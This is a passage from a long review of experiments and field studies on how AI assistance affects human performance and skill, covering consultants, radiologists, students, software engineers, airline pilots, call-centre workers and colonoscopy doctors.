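A natural experiment with the same model suggests the opposite. From 12 June to 1 July 2026, a US export-control directive cut off all customers' access to Fable 5. The best model they could still use was Opus 4.8, which scored 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of coding ability. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026), whose title states its finding, compares how the share of pull requests that projects accepted changed for developers who had used Fable 5 and for those who never had. It also follows developers through eight other model upgrades.

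The directive's timing was unrelated to how any developer's work was going, so the study is stronger than an ordinary comparison of users with non-users. It still depends on the assumption that both groups' acceptance rates would otherwise have changed in the same way. The acceptance rate may also be a poor measure of how much AI helps. Developers with a weaker model can give it easier jobs, or fix more of its code before submitting it, and their pull requests will then be accepted as often as before. In METR's pilot, the task and the hours were fixed, so a better model's advantage could appear only in the result.

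### Consultants at the edge of a model's competence

In 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran an experiment with 758 management consultants, some with GPT-4 and others without AI, and described it in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. When the work was within GPT-4's abilities, such as developing ideas for a new shoe, the consultants who had it completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster, according to Margondai and colleagues.

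Another task required the consultants to combine a company's figures with notes from interviews. About 84% of those without AI found the right answer, and the share was 19 percentage points lower among those with GPT-4. The researchers chose this task because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong, so the experiment shows that a plausible wrong answer can mislead professionals but does not show how often that happens in consulting.

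Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the frontier jagged because AI may be able to do one task but not another that looks equally hard to a person. Newer models can probably do much of what GPT-4 could not, perhaps including this task. But a better model may make its users less careful. In an earlier experiment by Dell'Acqua, recruiters with a high-quality AI evaluated résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect. Aouad and colleagues' model allows for this kind of fall in effort.

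### Doctors and the decision to defer

The consultants relied on the AI too much. Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found a more complicated problem among radiologists who used CheXpert, an image classifier that reads chest X-rays. CheXpert performed better than two-thirds of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not raise their accuracy on average. Autor and Manyika explain that the radiologists often overrode its confident predictions and often gave up their own better judgement when its predictions were uncertain.

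They also treated the AI's answer as independent of their own, although both were based on the same image. Suppose a doctor and an AI each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and yes and no are equally likely to be correct. If their errors are independent, they are right in 94% of the cases where they agree (0.64 out of 0.68). If they always make the same errors, they are right in only 80% of those cases, and the agreement should not make the doctor more confident.

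In a study of mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists saw suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Their accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when the suggestions were wrong. Margondai and colleagues note that experience reduced this effect but did not remove it. General advice to trust AI more would have helped some of the radiologists in Agarwal's study but made those in Dratsch's less accurate. Both groups lacked a way to tell which of the AI's answers were wrong.

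### Beating the person and beating the machine

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) distinguishes two standards for judging a person and an AI working together. Human augmentation means the pair does better than the person alone. Synergy means the pair does better than either alone.

In an experiment by Goh and colleagues, physicians who used GPT-4 had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for physicians without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Without testing the model alone, the researchers would have concluded only that it did not help physicians much.

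Augmentation in this sense is also a weaker standard than amplification. An assessor who decides 80% of claims correctly alone would meet it by accepting every decision proposed by an AI that is right 90% of the time.

If she uses her own judgement instead, she can do worse than the AI. Suppose she and the AI each decide whether to pay or refuse 1,000 claims, and their errors are independent. They disagree about 260 claims. The table compares two ways she might settle these disagreements.

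| Who would be right alone | Claims | Correct if she overrides the AI in 40% of disagreements | Correct if she overrides 75% of its errors and 20% of its correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 720 | 720 | 720 |
| Only the AI | 180 | 108 | 144 |
| Only the assessor | 80 | 32 | 60 |
| Neither | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 860 | 924 |

In the first case, she and the AI together are right 86% of the time, which is better than her 80% but worse than the AI's 90%. They do worse than the AI alone because she overrides it just as readily when it is right as when it is wrong, and it is right in most of their disagreements. To improve on the AI, she has to be more than 2.25 times as likely to override a wrong decision as a correct one (180/80 = 2.25). In the second case she is almost four times as likely, and together they are right 92.4% of the time.

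They could achieve at most 98%, since both are wrong about 20 claims. That limit depends on how much their mistakes overlap. If she misjudged 80 of the 100 claims that the AI gets wrong, even perfect overriding would bring them only to 92%.

### Results across many experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. They used Hedges' *g*, which is the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). If scores follow a bell curve, this puts the average assisted person above about 74% of unassisted people. But people with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.23).

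The losses were concentrated in decisions, whereas people and AI gained from working together when they created something, such as a text. One possible reason is that a text has many parts, so a person can supply the facts and let the AI improve the wording, but someone choosing between two answers can only accept or reject the AI's choice. Which partner was stronger mattered even more. The combination outperformed the person alone by a *g* of 0.46 when the person was better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

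Most of these experiments used simple classifiers from before ChatGPT, and Margondai and colleagues warn that the results varied greatly between experiments. The same team's *AutoAnalysis* (2026) updates the analysis with newer AI. People with AI still do better than people alone by a similar margin. But in the 171 results that also include a score for the AI alone, people with AI still do worse than whichever of the two does better alone, by 0.35 (confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52).

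The comparison with the better partner is slightly unfair, because the partner who scores higher in an experiment is often partly lucky. If the person and the AI were equally good and the researchers tested each 50 times, luck alone would put the higher average about 0.08 above the true level, which is too little to explain a shortfall of 0.35.

Better ways of choosing between a person's answer and an AI's could make answers much more accurate. In one set of 717 questions in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), people alone were right 46.1% of the time, Anthropic's Sonnet model 53.4%, and people with Sonnet's help 50.2%. Someone who always knew whether to believe the unaided person or Sonnet would have reached 70.4%. The researchers tried several automatic rules for deciding when to use the person's answer, but the best of them only equalled Sonnet's score.

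But some people working with an AI that is better than them do outperform the AI alone. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 71% alone, above the human average, and people who worked with it scored higher still. Even Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that scored 39% alone, helped people score higher than they did by themselves. Users differed in how much they gained, and most of that variation remained after controlling for how often the AI would have answered each question correctly alone. Successful users asked for what they needed and checked the answers. Agarwal's radiologists could not question CheXpert in this way, which may partly explain why they gained nothing from it.

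In many jobs, people are probably still better than AI at the work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for an employee. The earlier experiments suggest that people gain most from AI in jobs where they are better than it.

Whether a person's overrides improve the result depends on the AI's accuracy as well as the person's skill. Suppose an assessor who judges 80% of claims correctly on her own overrides 60% of the AI's errors and 4% of its correct decisions. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, she and the AI together reach 85%, and with one that is right 90% of the time, they reach 92%. Once the AI is right more than about 94% of the time, her overrides do more harm than good. With an AI that is right 97% of the time, her overrides would lower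 the result to 95%, although she would be no less skilled than before.

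## Experiments after the assistant is removed

A claims assessor who writes good letters with an assistant may be learning from it, or she may only be passing on what it writes. To find out, researchers let one group practise with AI and another without it, then test both without it. If the groups were alike at the start, a lower score in the AI group means that its members learned less from practice.

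Most randomized trials of AI so far have tested for never-skilling, where people fail to develop a skill because they rely on the assistant. Deskilling, the loss of skills people already have, takes longer to appear. The most detailed tests of established skills come from airline pilots and are older than today's AI.

### Fractions and reading after ten minutes of help

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues report three experiments, each about 15 minutes long, with 1,222 American adults. In the first, 354 people worked through 12 fraction problems of increasing difficulty. Just over half had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar, already supplied with each problem and its solution, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the same three problems alone. People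 could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on correct answers.

The table shows how people did on the final problems, without AI, in all three experiments.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, corrected version | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
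| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The true gap in the first experiment is probably smaller than 17 points. Liu and colleagues left out anyone who had solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people with GPT-5 could solve that many without understanding fractions. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. If all 49 would have scored zero on the final problems, the full groups would have had almost equal averages, at about 55%.

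Liu and colleagues corrected the problem in a new version of the experiment. The 667 participants first did three easy problems without AI, and the researchers excluded those who got all three wrong or failed the attention check, about one in eight in each group. The control group also had a sidebar, which showed worked examples and disappeared before the final problems. The gap in solve rates shrank to 6 percentage points. Chance would seldom produce a gap that large, but could easily explain the difference in skipping. In the reading experiment, which used questions in the style of American college entrance tests, there were clear differences in both solve rates and skipping.

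A skipped problem counts as wrong, so part of each gap comes from people not trying. Skipping can explain up to 3 of the 6 points in the corrected fractions experiment and up to 7 of the 13 in the reading one. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's idea of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels like more effort. These experiments can't show whether that effect wears off within the hour or builds up over months of use, because the final problems came immediately after the AI was removed. Flat pay also matters, because someone who earns the same for skipping has little reason to continue, whereas an assessor whose assistant breaks down still has to answer the customer.

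The fractions results are not evidence of deskilling either. Most adults learned fractions at school and would not forget them in ten minutes. The control group had just practised on a dozen problems, while many people in the AI group had copied the answers. In both fractions experiments, one of the three final problems was an exact repeat of a practice problem, which helped anyone who had worked it out the first time.

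After the corrected experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people in the AI group how they had used it. The 61% who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. The harm therefore seems to fall on people who ask for answers outright, but people chose how to use the AI, so this comparison was not randomized. The two groups had similar scores on the easy problems at the start, but three easy problems are a poor measure of skill or patience.

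The remaining 12% said they had not used the AI, and they solved 89% of the final problems, 12 points more than the control group, which had also worked without AI. That gap is as large as the one between the control group and the people who asked for answers. The non-users' lead probably reflects the kind of person who ignores an assistant, and people who ask it for answers may differ from the average just as much in the other direction.

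### Six ways of using an assistant

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) report the trial mentioned earlier, in which software engineers averaged 50% on a quiz after using AI and 67% after working without it. All 52 regularly used the programming language Python, but none had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs using Trio. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write both programs in full.

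Shen and Tamkin report that scores were 17% lower with AI, but the difference they give, 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, is closer to 15%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. Some people in that group spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

Shen and Tamkin partly anticipated the objection that programmers no longer need to learn a library if AI can write the code. They left code-writing questions out of the quiz because an AI system or a web search can easily fix mistakes in syntax. Instead they tested whether people understood the library's main ideas, could read code and could find errors in it, which are skills needed to check an AI's work. The gap between engineers with and without AI was largest for finding errors. A typical engineer without AI had run into three errors while programming, compared with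 one for a typical engineer with AI. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding the ideas that the quiz tested, so fixing them was useful practice.

More than half of the participants had at least seven years of programming experience. Never-skilling can therefore also affect experienced people when their work requires something new. There is no evidence from the trial that they lost skills they already had.

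Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted people in the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
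| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

People who asked the assistant for explanations, or asked it only about concepts, learned about as much as the engineers without AI. Those who let it write or repair the code without asking how it worked learned much less. Typing the AI's code instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference to quiz scores, so thinking about the code seems to have mattered more than typing it.

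Shen and Tamkin divided only 24 people among six patterns, so the groups are small. The highest score is the average of two people, who might have done equally well without AI. The people who kept asking the assistant to fix their code may have been struggling from the start, which would explain both their low scores and their slow work. Shen did the work on a fellowship run by Anthropic, which states that this part of the analysis does not establish that the patterns caused the scores.

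The instructions may also have made the average loss larger than it would be at work. Participants were paid a flat fee to work as fast as they could, and would never need Trio again. An engineer who expects to maintain a program for years has more reason to understand it. On the other hand, Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when using coding agents, which they did not test, because an agent requires less thought about what to ask.

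### An open chatbot and a guided tutor

Researchers have to decide at random who can get answers if they want to separate the effect of asking for them from the kind of person who asks. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) did roughly this in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, and the students practised and then took a closed-book exam with similar problems. The practice and the exam counted towards their grades, so the students had more reason to try than Liu's participants.

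Some classes practised with only their books and notes. Others had a chatbot based on GPT-4 that worked much like ChatGPT. A third group had a tutor, also based on GPT-4, that was instructed to give hints without revealing the answer. Teachers had supplied the tutor with correct solutions and common mistakes.

| Practice condition | Practice score, out of 100 | Exam score without AI, out of 100 |
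|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28 | 32 |
| Open chatbot | 42 (48% higher) | 27 (17% lower) |
| Guided tutor | 65 (127% higher) | 32 (about the same) |

Within the margin of error, the open chatbot's true effect on exam scores could be a loss of anywhere between 3% and 30%, while the guided tutor's could be anything from a loss of about 9% to a gain of about 7%. The tutor therefore caused no detectable harm, but its very high practice scores did not carry over to the exam.

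Bastani and colleagues conclude that the open chatbot harmed students mainly because they used it as a "crutch" instead of working through the problems. The chatbot answered the practice problems correctly only 51% of the time when asked repeatedly, but the loss on the exam was hardly larger for problems where it tended to reason wrongly. This suggests that students did not do worse mainly because they learned its mistakes. The experiment is good evidence of never-skilling over a single lesson, though the exam came too soon to show what students would remember a month later.

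Students with the open chatbot did not realize they had learned less, and those with the guided tutor overestimated how well they had done on the exam. The weakest students gained most during practice, so a teacher who looked only at practice scores would have thought they were catching up, but the usual spread of scores returned once the AI was gone.

Guardrails are not always necessary. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave an AI tutor to some of 334 university students preparing for an exam with rewards for good results. The tutor raised test scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and students with unrestricted access did better than those who first had to read on their own. These students were studying a text, whereas the Turkish students had exercises that the chatbot could do for them.

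### AI tutors over weeks and terms

Longer trials avoid the objection that a few minutes are too short to show much, but they also change other things besides the use of AI. *Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team, Google and Fab AI, 2026) describes an eight-week trial with 1,763 junior secondary students in Sierra Leone. The researchers randomly assigned 48 mathematics classes either to continue as usual or to spend about half their lessons using Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini that asks students questions as they work. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th.

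Google equates this gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress, which implies that students normally gain only 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations in a year. The gain is therefore smaller than the comparison suggests, though still substantial for eight weeks. Ghahramani (2026) reports in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* that Gemini gave direct solutions in only 2% of its messages, and that the share of students' questions that sought solutions fell from 25% in the first week to 10% in the last.

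Teachers planned these lessons, led discussions and moved around the room helping pairs of students. The trial measured the combined effect of this teaching and the AI, so it cannot show how much the same lessons would have achieved without AI. Students who were already strong in mathematics benefited most. Google was testing its own product, although it registered the trial's design in advance.

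The effects in Tennessee were much smaller. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed 18 middle schools for two years. The study randomly assigned grades within each school to use Khan Academy's practice software, with its AI tutor Khanmigo, in daily remedial mathematics sessions. Khanmigo coaches students without giving answers. Mathematics scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to the 52nd or 53rd.

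Earlier studies suggest that Khan Academy produces about the same gain without an AI tutor. Almost every student tried Khanmigo, but the typical student sent it a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The trial is therefore better evidence about practice software than about learning from AI, but it shows that a tutor designed to protect learning may do little good if students can ignore it.

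The school trials in Turkey, Sierra Leone and Tennessee differ in length, teaching methods and software, so nobody can say which difference explains their results. One plausible explanation is how much practice the AI displaced, which Caosun and Aral's model depends on. The open chatbot in Turkey did exercises that students would otherwise have done themselves, while Gemini in Sierra Leone mostly prompted students to do more of the thinking. Feedback may also matter. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, suggests that it may explain why call-centre staff kept some of their gains when their AI was unavailable, since they could see how customers reacted to its advice.

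### The comparison with calculators

Margondai and colleagues cite meta-analyses of calculator use that found gains in students' skills, not the losses people had feared. These meta-analyses draw on far more evidence than exists about AI and learning, and they are a good reason not to predict a general decline in skill from a quiz taken minutes after a task.

However, if the students had calculators during the test, higher scores would show only that they performed better with calculators.

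Calculators also leave more of the work to the student than chatbots do. A student with a calculator still has to realise that a word problem calls for division, while a chatbot can solve the whole problem. Margondai and colleagues consider this a reason generative AI might do harm where calculators did not, but they call it a hypothesis with limited support. The Turkish trial fits the hypothesis, since students learned less with the chatbot that would solve the problem for them.

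The problems in Liu's fractions experiments were already written out as sums, so a calculator with a fraction key could also have solved them. If a third group had used such a calculator and then done as badly without it as the AI group did without the assistant, the short-term loss would have little to do with generative AI. It would also be easier to believe that the loss disappears in ordinary teaching, as it apparently did with calculators.

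It is also not obvious that adults need to do fractions by hand. Liu and colleagues reply that children have to master fractions before they can learn algebra. That is a good reason to protect the skill in school, but it makes children never learning it a more serious concern than adults who have already learned it performing poorly for a quarter of an hour.

### What airline pilots keep and lose

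Airline pilots can show what happens to established skills, because they learn to fly by hand and then spend years supervising automation. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, switching off different parts of the automation. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, most of them in highly automated aircraft.

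An autopilot moves the controls, while a flight director shows the pilot which movements to make. Only 2 of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with both switched off, but the group still flew well by hand. When the pilots flew towards the airport without either system, they strayed off course on 1 of 48 occasions and missed 7 of 48 speed targets. They missed 4 of 48 speed targets with the autopilot on, and the difference could be due to chance.

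The pilots sometimes did worse with partial automation than with none. While climbing away from an abandoned landing, they missed 12 of 32 speed targets with the autopilot off but the flight director and automatic throttle on. With all three off, they missed 2 of 32. Casner and colleagues suspect that the automatic throttle, or pilots' understanding of it, causes problems when the autopilot is off.

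The pilots did much worse at navigation. A flight computer normally tracks the aircraft's position and directs it along the route. Without it, the pilots had to use radio beacons and charts, which they had all learned to do but no longer practised. Only one completed the exercise without a significant error. Seven were wrong by two nautical miles or more about where to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude for the approach. Nearly all could still operate the radio equipment, but they had difficulty keeping track of where they were and what they had to do next.

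Casner and colleagues also introduced instrument faults and secretly disabled the system that normally warns of them. The pilots almost always noticed that something was wrong, but many did not work out what it was or prevent the consequences. With a faulty altimeter, 12 of the 16 left their assigned altitude, although other altimeters in the cockpit were working. When every airspeed reading was wrong, as on Air France Flight 447, 15 of the 16 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and half set it off at least four times.

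These results support only part of Bainbridge's argument, since she expected manual control to deteriorate too.

It is less certain whether the pilots had lost the other skills. Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores to compare with, unlike the researchers in the Polish colonoscopy study, and they had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation. Deskilling is a likely explanation for the navigation results, because all 16 pilots had trained thoroughly in navigation and a 1971 experiment had found the same pattern of forgetting. In that experiment, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to proficiency and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots still controlled the aircraft well, but their memory for procedures had deteriorated significantly.

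Fault diagnosis may be closer to never-skilling. Three of the 16 pilots did not report considerable early training in it, and pilots who had practised it in recent airline training did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures. If so, many pilots never learned to handle an unfamiliar one, and more practice of the same kind would do little good.

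A pilot who takes over from a failed computer needs to know where the aircraft is and which instrument to believe. The old equipment partly served to test those abilities without the computer's help, although an airline pilot may never again need to navigate by radio beacon, just as an adult may never again need to divide fractions by hand.

Attention may determine which pilots keep their skills. The experimenters asked pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. With the flight computer on, pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time, compared with 5% when they navigated without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors, and mind wandering accounted for about 30% of the variation in errors between pilots. Pilots who follow what the computer is doing may keep their skills, or some people may be less attentive with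 or without a computer. Casner and colleagues recommend either more practice or closer monitoring of the automation, but they are not sure that people can keep their minds on a system that seldom fails.

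## Field studies in call centres, hospitals and online learning

Most experiments end too soon to show what happens to people who work or study with AI every day, but field studies can follow them for months or years.

### A chat assistant for support workers

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) is the well-known call-centre study in which the weakest workers gained most from an AI assistant. It covers 5,172 support workers, most of them in the Philippines, who used text chat to help small American businesses with one company's payroll and accounting software. A chat took about 40 minutes, most of it spent diagnosing the problem. The assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Only the workers saw the suggestions, which they could edit or ignore.

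The company introduced the assistant gradually, mainly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. Two trainers ran all the induction sessions and the budget limited the number of places, so people in the same team got access at different times. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could therefore compare changes in workers' output after they got the assistant with changes over the same months among colleagues still without it. Workers who got the assistant were already resolving 2.0 problems an hour beforehand and resolved 2.5 afterwards, while those who never got it resolved 1.7, so comparing the two groups directly would have overstated the assistant's effect. After allowing for this earlier difference and for time in the job, the assistant raised output by 0.30 problems an hour, or 15%.

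With the assistant, the least skilled fifth of workers resolved 36% more problems per hour. The most skilled fifth resolved no more per hour than before, and their resolution rate and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Newcomers who had the assistant from the start were resolving 2.5 problems an hour after two months, a level others took eight to ten months to reach.

Managers chose who got access first, so the study is not a randomized trial. The company ran a randomized pilot with about 50 workers, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no record of who was in its control group. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a later field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, also found shorter chats and higher customer ratings, but no fall in repeat contacts from customers. It found signs that the AI disrupted the way top performers worked.

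### What happened during outages

Workers made these gains while using the assistant. To find out whether they had also learned something, Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at outages, which lasted from a few minutes to a few hours. One morning in September 2020, for example, an engineer crashed the system while testing it.

When the assistant was down, workers finished chats 15% to 25% faster than they had before they started using it. Those with only a month of use were hardly faster, but those with three months were clearly faster, as one would expect if they were learning. Workers who had followed the assistant's suggestions closely in their first month were faster during outages, but those who had mostly ignored them were not.

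This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the 15% gain, because outages were rare and customers may have brought different problems during them. The estimates even imply that people worked faster without the assistant than with it, since chats were only 10% to 15% shorter when it was working. The time it takes to read suggestions could explain this, but so could chance or easier chats. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no record of whether each chat solved the customer's problem, only of how long it lasted, so they could not distinguish workers who had become better at diagnosis from those who had merely become brisker. Still, chats did not become longer during outages, as they should have if the assistant had badly eroded workers' skills.

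The workers had also kept practising, because they followed only 38% of the assistant's suggestions on average, and it normally made no suggestions in 30% to 40% of chats.

### Top workers' habits and pay

The assistant's developer trained it on the company's past chats, labelled by how well they had gone, and gave extra weight to those of top performers. Good support workers have many habits that are hard to write down as rules, such as asking more questions before they suggest a solution. A language model can learn these habits from examples and suggest them to other workers. Managers had tried to teach the same habits in weekly coaching sessions, but had time to review only a few chats and often just told people to work faster.

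After the assistant arrived, weaker workers changed their wording more than stronger ones did, and the two groups' chats became more alike, rising from 0.55 to 0.61 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Some of that change could reflect the questions customers were asking, but the pattern fits the idea that the assistant spread good practice. That would also explain why the best workers gained so little, since many of the suggestions came from people like them.

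The best workers could even lose money. Managers estimated that bonuses for meeting targets made up 20% to 40% of a typical worker's pay, and said that companies often raise a target when too many people meet it. Suppose the target is 2.5 problems an hour. A weaker worker improves from 2.0 to 2.6 with the assistant and earns the bonus, while the best worker stays at 3.0. If the company then raises the target to 3.1, the best worker loses her bonus because of a tool trained partly on her own chats. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on pay, so they could not check whether this happened.

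Top workers also have little reason to keep finding better answers. Over time they followed more of the assistant's suggestions, even though the quality of their chats had fallen. If they stop working out solutions themselves, later versions of the assistant will have fewer new ones to learn from. Acemoglu and colleagues' model describes the same problem. A worker who solves an unfamiliar fault gets credit for one chat, but everyone who uses the assistant benefits. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that companies may need to pay people for contributing to the training data. One manager told them that some contact centres already ask skilled staff to review the AI's suggestions and write better ones.

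### Polish colonoscopies before and after AI

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) measured the adenoma detection rate in a Polish colonoscopy study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. This rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. A higher rate goes with better prevention of bowel cancer, because doctors can remove adenomas before they turn into cancer.

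In late 2021, four centres installed an AI detector that marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen during colonoscopies. From then on, it was automatically switched on for some days and off for others. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 colonoscopies from roughly the three months before installation with 648 done without the detector in the three months afterwards. The 19 doctors averaged 27.6 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Romańczyk was surprised by the result and suspected that doctors had come to rely too much on the AI, according to Rogelberg (2025).

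Patients in the later period were younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, which would lower the detection rate. But more of them were men (45% instead of 38%), which would raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower in the later period, compared with 27% before adjustment, so these two differences don't explain the fall. Finer differences in age or different reasons for the examination might, because the adjustment only separated patients under 60 from the rest, and the reason was unknown in more than a third of cases. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the season or a longer trend could be responsible. The earlier period was mostly in autumn and the later one mostly in winter.

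Budzyń and colleagues also do not list withdrawal time among the data they collected. This is how long the doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the instrument out. If the clinics were busier that winter and doctors spent less time looking, they would have found fewer adenomas without losing any skill.

Critics also point out that other measures did not clearly fall, but these results are weaker evidence against deskilling than they seem. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy dropped from 0.54 to 0.43, about a fifth, which is as large as the drop in the detection rate. Chance could explain this difference, because the number of adenomas varies more between patients and is therefore harder to estimate. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, but doctors found only about 90 of them in the whole study, too few to reveal a decline of a fifth.

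The speed of the change is a stronger reason to doubt that the doctors lost skill. They used AI in only about half of their colonoscopies in the later period. In Caosun and Aral's example, handing over half the work for three months would lower skill by about 4%, whereas the detection rate fell by 21%. The example's rate of forgetting is only illustrative, but doctors with decades of practice would have to forget remarkably fast to produce the Polish result.

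The doctors may instead have changed how they searched. In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors who rely on AI to spot growths may pay more attention to exposing the whole lining of the bowel or judging which growths matter. If so, they should have improved at those tasks, which the study did not measure. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when a detector was on, and infer that the doctors were waiting for it to mark growths. A doctor who kept this habit on days without AI would miss more adenomas, even if she could still recognise every adenoma she looked at.

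Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that they had meant the study to generate hypotheses, and that clinical trials must determine whether the effect is real. They did not address the differences between patients or the missing withdrawal times. They also warned that the effect could distort trials of AI. If doctors get worse without AI during a trial, the AI will look better by comparison. A pooled analysis of 20 trials found that AI raised detection rates by 8.1 percentage points. A six-point fall in unassisted performance would account for most of that gain if it also occurred in those trials.

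### Later colonoscopy studies

A Norwegian trial by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and recorded how often each doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

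| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After allowing for differences between doctors, Pedersen and colleagues found almost no change among the less experienced ones. Without that adjustment, the group appears to have kept part of its gain, because the doctors who found the most polyps also did most of the colonoscopies in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two, so the trial does not rule out a modest loss.

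Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. They tested doctors after taking the AI away, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also never have relied on the AI, since they found no more polyps with it than without. The Norwegian figures would not show a decline in spotting polyps smaller than 5 millimetres.

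Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years and also found that their detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster than before. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on the study, calls this a reassuring signal. Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious because doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI, which could hide a loss of skill.

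### Cancer specialists who felt their judgement dulling

*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) is a year-long study of 42 staff at a North American hospital system that had begun using AI to plan radiation treatment. The software proposed how much radiation each part of the body should receive, and staff reviewed and adjusted the plan. The study included 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 observed sessions in which staff thought aloud as they worked. These methods can record what doctors notice about their own work, which detection rates do not measure.

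Planning became 15% faster, and the plans were slightly better at sparing healthy organs. But one specialist who used to draw up three or four candidate plans by hand now often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's plan. A senior doctor said, "My intuition is rusting", explaining that he less often sensed when something was wrong with a complex plan. By the ninth month, at least three of the seven planning specialists said they had become slower or less proficient at planning by hand. When the researchers asked a couple of them to make a plan without AI, they took longer than they used to.

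That exercise was informal, and Ehsan and colleagues do not report how long it took or how long such a plan used to take. The rest of the evidence for lost skill is self-reported. The staff discussed the problem together in workshops, which may have encouraged them to describe it in similar terms, and some worried that managers would use the AI to justify cutting jobs. Other evidence suggests that their judgement still worked. One doctor said that in one month his team had caught 23 violations of dose limits that the AI had missed, and another ignored the AI's plans for patients with unusual anatomy.

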